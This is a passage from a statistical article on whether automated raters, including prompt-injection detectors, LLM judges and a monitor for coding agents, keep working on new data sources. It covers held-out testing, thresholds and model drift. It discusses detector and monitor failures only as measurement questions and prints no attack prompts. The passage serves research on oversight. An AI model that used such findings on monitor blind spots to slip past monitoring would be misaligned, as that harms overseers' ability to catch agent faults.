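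Ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, gave the probe an AUC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912, so the share of malicious–benign pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with activations from three other models:

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out | Published gap |
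|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.)

These gaps are rough estimates. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin used the layer and token position that gave the best held-out accuracy and did not repeat that choice within each fold, so the held-out AUCs may be too high. The choice can matter a good deal. On Llama, held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tried. But each held-out AUC also pools scores from differently fitted probes, which can make it too low. The gaps are at least similar in size to those that Leinonen and colleagues found for heart recordings.

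Accuracy on each dataset avoids the pooling problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which contain new prompts from a known source:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
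| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

Accuracy on the official test sets was a poor predictor of where the probe would fail. The probe scored highest on Mosscap, where its accuracy then fell by 20 points. The small gap on Deepset means little, because its test set has only 116 prompts.

The probe's results on a single dataset also varied with the model that supplied the activations. On InjecAgent, which contains only malicious prompts, the probe caught 98.9% of them using activations from Llama 3.1 8B and none using activations from Qwen 3.5 2B.

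### Datasets with only one class

Eleven of the 17 held-out sources (Gandalf and Mosscap count as one) contain only one class. When such sources are pooled, recognising the dataset is often enough to predict the label, as in the example with the cooking assistant. The gap is not limited to these sources, though. On five datasets that contain both classes, Fomin found an average accuracy loss of 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2.

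The 12.5-point figure excludes BIPIA, a dataset that is 95% malicious. The published average with BIPIA included is 41.1 points, which cannot describe the main probe, because that probe's held-out accuracy on BIPIA is 63.1% and it can have lost at most 36.9 points there. The 12.5-point figure may also come from a different version of the probe. As a rough check, the gap on the official test sets averages about 15 points across the four mixed datasets in the table above, weighting each dataset by its size in the held-out tests. The loss on mixed datasets therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

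The pool still contained single-class datasets in every fold, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap a team would see if it collected both classes from every source.

### Measuring reliance on shortcuts

The classifier that told Fomin's datasets apart with 96.6% accuracy (guessing would give 5.6%) used features from a sparse autoencoder. This kind of network rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature ideally stands for one concept. On the raw activations that the main probe used, the classifier's accuracy was 89.1%. The shortcut was therefore still easily available to the probe, but this doesn't establish that the probe used it.

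A second measure, coefficient retention, looks at the weights of a classifier fitted to the autoencoder's features. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the classifier is fitted to all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when all the datasets are included. If its lowest weight is 1.8 when any one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.9. If its weight falls to 0.06 without one particular dataset, its retention is 0.03. One real feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

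Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. A simpler check, comparing how often a feature is active on malicious and on benign prompts, would have missed 6 of Llama's 14 shortcuts, because those features separated the two classes well across the whole pool.

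Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, a sensible feature for detecting it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between two features that carry the same information without changing any prediction. And because retention is a minimum over datasets, adding more datasets can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

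Deleting all 14 shortcuts did not improve the classifier, whose average AUC on held-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features probably took over their role, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 shortcuts cause the gap.

### Repairs that did not close the gap

*When Benchmarks Lie* also tests standard methods for making a classifier work on new sources. All but the last of these results are for Llama 3.1 8B:

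| Repair | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weight each dataset by the inverse of its size | −1.0 points |
| Weight each dataset by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 points |
| Balance the kinds of malicious prompt | −0.8 points |
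| Balance the two classes within each dataset | 0.0 points |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 points |

The result for class balancing is unsurprising because the main probe already balanced the classes overall. The second row shows that the directions that identify datasets must also help separate malicious prompts from benign ones, since removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. Removing the dataset-identifying directions also affected individual datasets far more than the average suggests, raising accuracy by 21.4 points on one and lowering it by 34.4 on another.

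Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better versions might close more of the gap. But some of the gap may not come from shortcuts. If a held-out dataset contains a kind of malicious prompt that the other datasets lack, reweighting those datasets can't add it.

### A panel of prompted judges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, held out datasets from a rater with far fewer fitted parts. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, starts with ten prompted judges, ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to much weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B. For each judge, a small model made of decision trees predicts the probability $r_k$ that the judge's score will be close to the human score. It bases this on features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic. For each item, the system picks the $K$ judges with the highest probabilities and averages their scores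 $s_k$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k}.$$

The fitted parts are the predictors, the panel size $K$ and the definition of "close". The judges themselves stay as they are.

The measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and subtracts the share that the system and the people rank in opposite orders from the share they rank in the same order. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that they agree on the order of 80% of pairs. In the table, the fixed jury is the plain average of all ten judges, or seems to be in the held-out runs:

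| Criterion | Source | Held out: Jury-on-Demand | Held out: fixed jury | Ordinary split: Jury-on-Demand | Ordinary split: fixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers | ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers | HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Relevance of answers | MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Groundedness of summaries | DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
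| Groundedness of summaries | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Groundedness of summaries | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Groundedness of summaries | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

(The published held-out figure for HotpotQA is −0.92. The minus sign must be a misprint, because the text describes Jury-on-Demand as the best method on that source.)

Jury-on-Demand did at least as well on every source when it had not been fitted to that source as when it had. Leaving out relevant data shouldn't help, so the small improvements probably come from differences between the runs. The ordinary-split figures are averages over ten random splits, each tested on a fifth of the data, while the held-out figures seem to come from one run on each source. The fixed jury's score on UniSumEval differs by 0.10 between the two kinds of run even though it has no fitted parts, which gives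 an idea of how much these differences matter.

Comparing the two juries within each kind of run removes some of this noise. Jury-on-Demand's average lead over the fixed jury was 0.04 on held-out sources and 0.01 under the ordinary split, so there is again no sign of a loss. On SummEval, it trailed the fixed jury both when the source was held out (0.63 against 0.68) and under the ordinary split (0.61 against 0.65). Li and colleagues single out SummEval as the source where their method generalised less well, but because it trailed under both splits, the shortfall is not clearly a failure to transfer.

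Little was lost because the judges could score text before anyone fitted the system. They may have seen some of these public datasets in pretraining, but nobody trained them on the labels for this purpose. The system used the labels only to learn which judges to trust, and part of what it learned applies to every source. Llama 3.2 3B never scored above 0.39 on a held-out source, while GPT-OSS-120B never scored below 0.40. A system that learned only to ignore the weakest judges would beat the plain average on most sources.

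A better baseline would therefore be a fixed panel of the judges that did best on the other sources. Under the ordinary split, Li and colleagues tested a fixed panel of the judges with the best validation scores. It beat Jury-on-Demand on all four groundedness sources and lost to it on all three relevance sources. The held-out results include no such panel and cover only two of the study's six combinations of task and criterion. They omit the completeness of answers, where Jury-on-Demand had its largest lead over the plain average under the ordinary split (0.50 to 0.38).

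The choice of measure explains some of the contrast with the malicious-prompt study. That study computed AUC on pooled sources, so a rater could raise its score by telling the sources apart. Li and colleagues computed tau within each source, which removes that advantage.

A rater that loses little when a dataset is held out can still perform unevenly across datasets. Jury-on-Demand's held-out scores range from 0.46 to 0.92, and the ranking of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges changed between benchmarks even though none of them had been fitted. The fall in DeepSeek's kappa after prompt tuning suggests that prompted judges can overfit too.

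### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

Kendall's tau, like AUC, does not change if every score shifts by the same amount, but the results at a fixed threshold do. Suppose the scores of benign items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of malicious items have mean 2 and the same spread. A team sets the threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of benign items exceed it. On a new source, every score may shift by the same amount:

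| Shift in all scores | AUC | Malicious items caught | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 37% | 1% |
| Down by 1 | 0.92 | 9% | 0.04% |
| Up by 1 | 0.92 | 75% | 9% |

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reports results for a prompted judge that look like both kinds of shift. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, had to say whether an input was malicious, and its score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Biswas set the threshold so that 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset exceeded it, and then kept it fixed:

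| Test data | AUC | Malicious items missed | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to set the threshold | 0.960 | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from another dataset | 0.961 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Documents, first kind of malicious content | 0.929 | 46.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents, second kind of malicious content | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |

The judge ranked prompts as well on the second dataset as on the first, but it flagged nearly nine times as many benign prompts as intended. In the last row, the AUC fell by only 5 points, but the judge missed four fifths of the malicious items. It flagged almost no benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the malicious ones without flagging many more benign ones.

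A threshold can also reverse the order of two detectors. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, chose thresholds on 149 validation prompts and froze them for three new test sets. Their thresholded measure is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and sensitivity, and macro-F1 averages it over the two classes. These are the results for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and for a logistic regression on text embeddings:

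| Test data | RoBERTa: AUC | Embeddings: AUC | RoBERTa: macro-F1 | Embeddings: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the fitting datasets | 0.982 | 0.933 | 0.954 | 0.830 |
| Largest new dataset (3,986 prompts) | 0.840 | 0.803 | 0.643 | 0.715 |

RoBERTa still ranked the prompts better on the new dataset, but it did worse at its frozen threshold. A team choosing between the two models on familiar data would have had no reason to expect this. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration was the cause, but they did not measure it.

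They also report that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, RoBERTa's sensitivity was 0.957 on the fitting datasets and 0.308 on the largest new one. Even the lower figure may overstate a deployed detector's performance, because they used the new dataset's own labels to choose the threshold that gave 5% false alarms. A threshold fixed in advance could give a very different false-alarm rate on new data.

Fomin found that the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Some of that range reflects the mix of labels. BIPIA, one of the datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, has so many malicious prompts that flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98. The mix of labels explains Deepset's result less well, since only 37% of its prompts are malicious and its best threshold was also 0.01. False-alarm rates at a fixed threshold don't depend on the mix of labels. At 0.5,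 the probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% of the emails in Enron.

A prompted judge that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, but rewording its prompt can have the same effect. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of a judging prompt. Depending on the version, the model flagged between 11% and 93% of one class of malicious prompts and between 0.5% and 18.9% of benign ones. With the version that produced the 93% rate, it also flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca, another set of ordinary instructions.

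If the AUC stays about the same in a held-out test but sensitivity and the false-alarm rate change, the problem is the threshold, which is usually easier to fix than a poor ranking.

### A monitor tested in one company

Unlike a dataset, a deployment has traffic that keeps changing, and its bad outputs are often rare. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents at Meta. Prompted classifiers check an agent's work for faults such as ignored instructions, endless loops and repeated failures to use tools. The worked examples in the prompts come from complaints by Meta engineers, and the team required at least 80% precision. The classifiers found at least one fault in 29% of about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of use.

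When the monitor detects a fault, it sends the agent a correction, and another prompted judge labels whether the agent recovered. This judge labeled the agent as recovered in 4,723 of 5,194 sessions with a single correction (90.9%). Nanda and colleagues checked "tens" of the judge's verdicts by hand and found a precision of 85.71%. A sample of 35 verdicts with 30 correct would match that figure and give a 95% interval of 71% to 94%.

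If the precision is 85.71%, the recovery rate is too high. About 4,048 of the 4,723 sessions would be true recoveries, which is 78% of all sessions. Even if the agent had also recovered in all 471 other sessions, the rate would be only 87%.

A 15-day randomised experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. The monitor ran on half of the traffic, where engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session and 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% in the other half. The monitor was therefore of some use at Meta, but the experiment does not measure how accurate the monitor's classifiers are.

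Nanda and colleagues say that they tested and deployed the monitor only at Meta, and that neither the benefits nor the categories of fault may carry over to other companies. Precision would probably change even if the classifiers' error rates stayed the same. If a classifier catches a share $s$ of faulty sessions and flags a share $f$ of sound ones, and a share $\pi$ of sessions is faulty, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

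The tool-failure classifier flagged 14% of sessions. If 14% of sessions really had the fault, and sensitivity and precision were both 80%, the classifier would flag 3.3% of the sessions without the fault. At a company where only 3% of sessions have the fault, the same classifier would have a precision of 43%, below the 80% the team required.

A single company can still hold out its own sources, such as a product, an engineering team or the model behind the agent. The classifiers flagged ignored instructions in 18.7% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, while flagged loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. These changes could reflect differences between the models or in how well the classifiers work on each. Hand-labelling a sample of sessions from both models would help distinguish the two explanations.

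### Testing at several sites

A team with one deployment site has no information about variation between sites, however many sessions it collects. Public datasets are an imperfect substitute for more sites. Fomin notes that holding out datasets understates the loss in deployment when the datasets were built the same way, and can understate or overstate it when they don't resemble real traffic.

Medical prediction research offers a better design for a multi-site test. Berg and colleagues held out each Norwegian cluster in turn, then applied their surgery models unchanged in Sweden and Denmark. The equivalent for an automated rater is to freeze its weights, prompt and threshold, run it at several companies or on several products, and have people label a sample of outputs from each.

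The sample has to include outputs that the rater did not flag. Labelling only flagged outputs measures precision but not misses, which are hard to count when faults are rare. In an invented example, a site has 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. The rater flags 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correctly, so it misses 200 bad outputs among the 99,000 it passed. If the team labels 500 of the passed outputs at random, it will find one bad output on average. Finding exactly one would be compatible with about 5 to 1,100 misses at the site, and so with a sensitivity between 42% and 99%.

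If most of the bad outputs that a rater misses score just below the threshold, the estimate will be more precise if more of the sample comes from that range and the results are weighted to correct for this. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a rater can also score bad outputs far below the threshold.

The team must also decide who labels the outputs. Each site's own annotators know its standards best, but if every site uses different people, a fall in agreement may come from the annotators rather than the rater. To distinguish these causes, the team can have a single panel label a few outputs from every site, in addition to the local annotators.

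## What a pass shows about the next source

Suppose a rater has passed on every held-out source. To conclude that it will work on the next one, a team needs four premises:

1. The next source could just as well have been one of the tested ones.
2. The rater, and the way people use it, stay the same.
3. The reference labels mean the same thing at every source.
4. The team tested enough sources that an unbroken run of passes would be unlikely if failures were common.

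If the first premise is false, the results apply to a population that doesn't include the next source. If the second is false, they apply to a different rater. If the third is false, the rater may have passed by agreeing with another standard or with someone else's mistakes. If the fourth is false, it may have passed by luck.

### How many passes are enough

Let $\theta$ be the share of sources in some large population on which the rater would fail. If a team draws $k$ sources at random, the chance that the rater passes on all of them is $(1-\theta)^k$. The 95% upper limit on $\theta$ is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

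$$(1-\theta_U)^k=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta_U=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

With six sources, $0.05^{1/6}=0.607$, so the limit is 39%. If one source fails, the limit solves $(1-\theta)^k+k\theta(1-\theta)^{k-1}=0.05$ instead.

| Sources tested | Upper limit if all pass | Upper limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 6 | 39% | 58% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 8% |

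In the example with six developers, if the passing line had been 75%, only developer 4, at 71%, would have failed, and the limit would have been 58%.

If the rater failed on more than 39% of sources, six passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This 39% limit is not the probability that the rater fails on the next source. Estimating that probability requires an assumption, made before the test, about $\theta$, the share of sources on which the rater fails. If every value of $\theta$ was equally plausible, the chance of failure on the next source after $k$ passes is $1/(k+2)$, or 12.5% after six. Someone with good reason to expect failure should put it higher.

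Two details weaken the limit in practice. First, a rater can pass by luck. A rater whose true accuracy on a source is 72% has about a 19% chance of scoring at least 75% on 200 items. If the test catches only 80% of failing sources, the limit after six passes rises from 39% to 49%. Requiring the lower end of each source's interval to exceed the passing threshold makes such false passes rare. Second, the formula applies to one frozen rater tested on $k$ fresh sources. A leave-one-source-out loop tests $k$ raters that share most of their fitting data, so their results are not independent and the limit is approximate.

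Even a good test result can support only a weak conclusion about the next source. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a model that checks whether a web agent's actions comply with a policy. Its accuracy was around 93% on the domains it was fitted to and averaged 90.8% on five domains held out in turn. If a pass means losing no more than five points, the rater passed on all five, but it could still fail on up to 45% of domains. The paper treats the small loss as evidence that the model does not rely mainly on superficial patterns. That is reasonable for patterns specific to one domain, but the test would not detect reliance on a pattern shared by all five.

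*REVELIO* (2025), a system that estimates how demanding a person's task is, was tested on four tasks, each held out in turn. AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.09 on a memory test and two video games, but by more than 0.4 on driving, to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. A team that had tried only the first three tasks would have had an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate for new tasks, so it would have had no grounds for expecting the system to work on driving.

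### Whether developers are a random sample

Teams test developers whose models are popular and easy to get, rather than drawing developers at random. There are also too few major developers to reach 59, or probably even 30.

With so few developers, it makes more sense to ask how the rater would do on the untested ones. Suppose a team picked six of 12 major developers at random. If the rater would fail on three of the 12, it would still pass on all six 9% of the time, so the team could not rule out failure on three of the six it had not tested. Testing all 12 would settle the matter for their current models. The only new sources would then be future developers and models, which nobody can sample yet.

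The developers are not independent of each other either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but sharing a company did not explain most of the agreement. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A list of known relationships between models could miss a pair like this.

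If the errors of $M$ models have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the models together are worth

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating rough quantities, which makes 30 models worth about 1.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three are worth about 1.2.

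These figures measure whether models make the same mistakes, not whether a rater fails on the same models, so they can't simply replace $k$ in the bound. For example, if three of six developers trained on one model's outputs, and the rater passes or fails on all three together, the team has run four independent tests, and the limit is 53% instead of 39%.

Similarity between developers makes a typical new developer's models more likely to resemble those already tested, so the rater may well work on them. But it also means that six passes provide little evidence about a developer who does things differently.

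### What exchangeability requires

Sources are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so any of them could equally well have come last. Exchangeable sources can still differ. The statistical model of Trippa and colleagues treats medical studies as exchangeable but lets them fall into clusters, for example by region. It can make predictions for a future study, which may belong to a known cluster or start a new one.

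Testing on sources that are too alike is a problem. De Jong and colleagues point out that if patients are exchangeable across hospitals, holding out a hospital amounts to ordinary cross-validation. It shows that the result is reproducible, but not that the model will work elsewhere.

A team can check the premise that the next source is like the tested ones by asking whether someone who knew all the sources, but none of the results, could have picked it out as different. A coding agent would be easy to pick out if every tested deployment was a consumer chatbot.

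For example, Wynants and colleagues fitted a cancer model to 2,263 patients from ten specialist centres, using data resampled from real patients with ovarian tumours. Its predicted risks were accurate at a new specialist centre, so holding out specialist centres would probably have given reassuring results. But in general hospitals, where 17% of the tumours were malignant instead of 43%, the model predicted 3,126 cancers when there were 1,629. A hundred more specialist centres would have lowered the bound to 3% without making this failure any less likely.

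### When the rater changes

Many prompted judges run on models that another company hosts and can replace. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much a change of version matters. Twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli had fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before the main collection. The audit included five pairs of an older and a newer version:

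| Versions compared | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in the average were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even between versions of Claude Sonnet, so a team could not have predicted the next shift from the last. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. The judge's correlation with the human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so a team that tracked only correlation would have missed the drop. Weighted kappa clearly changed in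 four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to miss such shifts too.

These comparisons are between versions with different names, and a team that can stay on one version avoids such changes. Sunkavalli checked for unannounced changes within a version by having the judges rescore 12 fixed essays at three points in the study, and found none. But by the second round, Claude Sonnet 4 had stopped responding because its provider had restricted access to it as a legacy model, so it has no scores on the study's English essays. A team that loses access to its validated judge can't test it on a new source and has to validate a replacement.

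The audit used a single hosting platform and models from four companies, so it cannot separate changes in the models from changes in how the platform runs them. For someone using a hosted judge, either kind of change means the judge is no longer the one that was validated.

Checking whether a judge has changed takes much less work than repeating the validation. In a later analysis of the same data, Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. The essays need no new human labels because the check only compares the judge's two versions.

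The way people use the rater also has to stay the same. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same essays, some became harsher and others more lenient, with shifts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A team that simplifies its rubric after validation should validate the rater again.

### When the labels change meaning

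People at different sites can interpret even simple questions differently. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe data on 2,407 patients examined by 40 clinicians. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from about 0% to 20% between clinicians, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about the definition of hormonal therapy. Annotators who decide whether a response is "harmful" could disagree far more.

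If a new site uses a different definition, the rater can fail there even though it applies the old one as well as before. A pass can also mislead, especially when a language model supplied the labels. Suppose the rater and the labelling model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts. They agree 60% of the time if they never err on the same item, 68% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they always err together, although the rater's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

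Models share errors often enough for this to matter. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models appeared more accurate than they were, because the marking model had made some of the same mistakes. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. It may also be growing, since both Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A team that relies on model-written labels should therefore have people label at least a sample from every source.

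### The case for the test and the case against it

The best argument for holding out sources is that it can refute a claim with little work. One developer on whose outputs a rater clearly fails is enough to disprove the claim that it works on any developer's outputs, provided the labels there are sound. A team that already has labels from several sources needs no new ones and only has to do some refitting. For the main classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie*, this meant refitting a logistic regression. Holding out sources also exposes shortcuts that improve a rater's score on an item-level split.

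The test is much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Testing a rater on six sources will reveal at least one failure 88% of the time if it would fail on 30% of sources, but only 47% of the time if it would fail on 10%.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that even good results in tens of varied locations cannot guarantee that a model will work in a new one, because patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model of Covid-19 deaths tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The prediction interval for its AUC in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87, and actual deaths could range from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. Testing the model on more groups would give a more precise estimate of this variation but would not reduce it.

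Testing in many places at once also can't show whether a model will stay accurate in later years. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery, was tested on British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011. At the start of that period it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so it still ranked patients by risk about as well, even as its predicted risks became far too high. Raters face a similar change when a new generation of models arrives, and the judges in the shelf-life study were less accurate on newer models.

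Acting on a model's predictions can also make them less accurate. If doctors treat the patients a model flags as high-risk, some of the predicted deaths will not happen, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. The problem is more direct for reward models, and the bound on failing sources does not apply to a policy trained on the rater's own scores.

These are good reasons not to call a rater "validated" without saying for what, but the test is still worth running. Van Calster and colleagues themselves recommend holding out each site in turn, then checking the rater locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. Six passes and a 39% limit can help a team decide whether to try a rater at a new site with human checks, but they would be a poor basis for letting it block responses there unsupervised.

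### Whether held-out estimates predict later performance

The most direct evidence comes from the heart-recording study by Leinonen and colleagues, in which leave-one-source-out estimates were about right on average but varied a lot. For the neural network with the most variable macro-averaged estimates, an estimate of 0.80 would be compatible with an actual AUC of 0.66 or 0.94. The five sources were also fairly similar by design. Leinonen and colleagues left out a sixth because it had 74 half-hour recordings, while the others had thousands lasting seconds or a couple of minutes. Excluding it was sensible, since only 21 of the 74 had the required diagnoses, but the study therefore did not test how well the estimates predict performance on an unusual source. The Norwegian surgery models had a similarly easy test, and their held-out errors were close to those in Sweden and Denmark.

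In drug discovery, Sheridan (2013) compared ways of splitting data to test models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. Random splits overestimated how well the models would predict the activity of later molecules, and holding out whole classes of molecule underestimated it. Fitting on earlier molecules and testing on later ones gave the closest estimates.

In *SIMPD*, Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) explain that order matters in this field because chemists design new molecules using the results from earlier ones. The later molecules are therefore neither a random sample of the project nor completely unfamiliar. Using data from Novartis projects, they developed an algorithm that splits a dataset to reproduce the typical differences between early and late molecules. These splits generally predicted performance on the later molecules better than random splits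 or splits by similarity did.

AI developers also build new models from old ones. Holding out all of a developer's models may therefore underestimate how well a rater will do on the next release in a known family, while a random split will probably overestimate it. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) similarly argues that when detectors of AI-generated images are tested on unseen generators, the tests should follow the order of release.

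*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) includes results by date for five detectors, all fitted to the same data. The published averages cover all 33 generators and the 14 released after December 2024, and the figures for the other 19 follow from them:

| Detector | AUC, 19 older generators | AUC, 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
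| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |

Someone choosing between DINO-MAC and B-Free by their performance on the older generators would have picked the one that did worse on the newest. Part of the drop may come from how a version of each detector was selected, since the selection dataset could include images from some of the older generators.

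However, newer models are not always harder. In *LLMTrace*, one detector of AI-written text had an F1 about 0.11 higher for each year later that a model was released. Resemblance to the fitting data probably mattered more than age. The oldest models in the test were small open ones, which were rare in that data, while the recent commercial models resembled much of it.

None of these studies tests a judge of quality or a reward model, so it is still unknown how well held-out results predict those raters' later performance. A team could find out by recording its leave-one-source-out estimate before each new developer or release arrives, then comparing it with the rater's performance on a labelled sample of the new outputs. After several new sources, the differences would show whether the estimates are biased and how far a single estimate can be trusted.

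## When a source fails: finding the cause and correcting the rater

A low score on a held-out source can come from the reference labels, the items, the threshold or the way the rater ranks outputs, and each cause needs a different repair. In an invented example, a rater that flags bad outputs has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on known developers. On a new developer, 10% of whose outputs are bad, these fall to 0.70 and 0.85.

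### Four checks, in order

| Check | Comparison | Sign that this is the cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | One panel relabels random items from known and new sources | The rater agrees with the panel equally well on both | Relabel the new source |
| Mix and difficulty | Sensitivity and specificity within each kind of item | They match those on known sources, kind by kind | Report results by kind |
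| Threshold | AUC on similar items from known and new sources | AUC holds, while sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions | Choose a new threshold |
| Ranking | The best result at any threshold on the new source | AUC is lower and no threshold passes | Refit, replace or restrict the rater |

Labels come first because the other three checks rely on them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a team that treats human labels as the truth measures the rater's agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. Suppose the invented rater still has its old error rates, but the new source's annotators miss 20% of bad outputs and mark 5% of good ones as bad. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, they label 125 as bad, 80 correctly and 45 wrongly. If their mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, the rater flags 72 of the 80 and about 2 of the 45. That is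 about 74 of 125, so its sensitivity appears to be 59% when it is 90%.

A team that knows its annotators' error rates can undo this. Let $s_H$ be the share of bad outputs that annotators label as bad, $f_H$ the share of good outputs they label as bad, $p$ the share of outputs the rater flags, and $u$ the share that both call bad. The share of outputs that are bad and flagged is then

$$\frac{u-f_H\,p}{s_H-f_H}=\frac{0.07425-0.05\times0.135}{0.80-0.05}=0.09.$$

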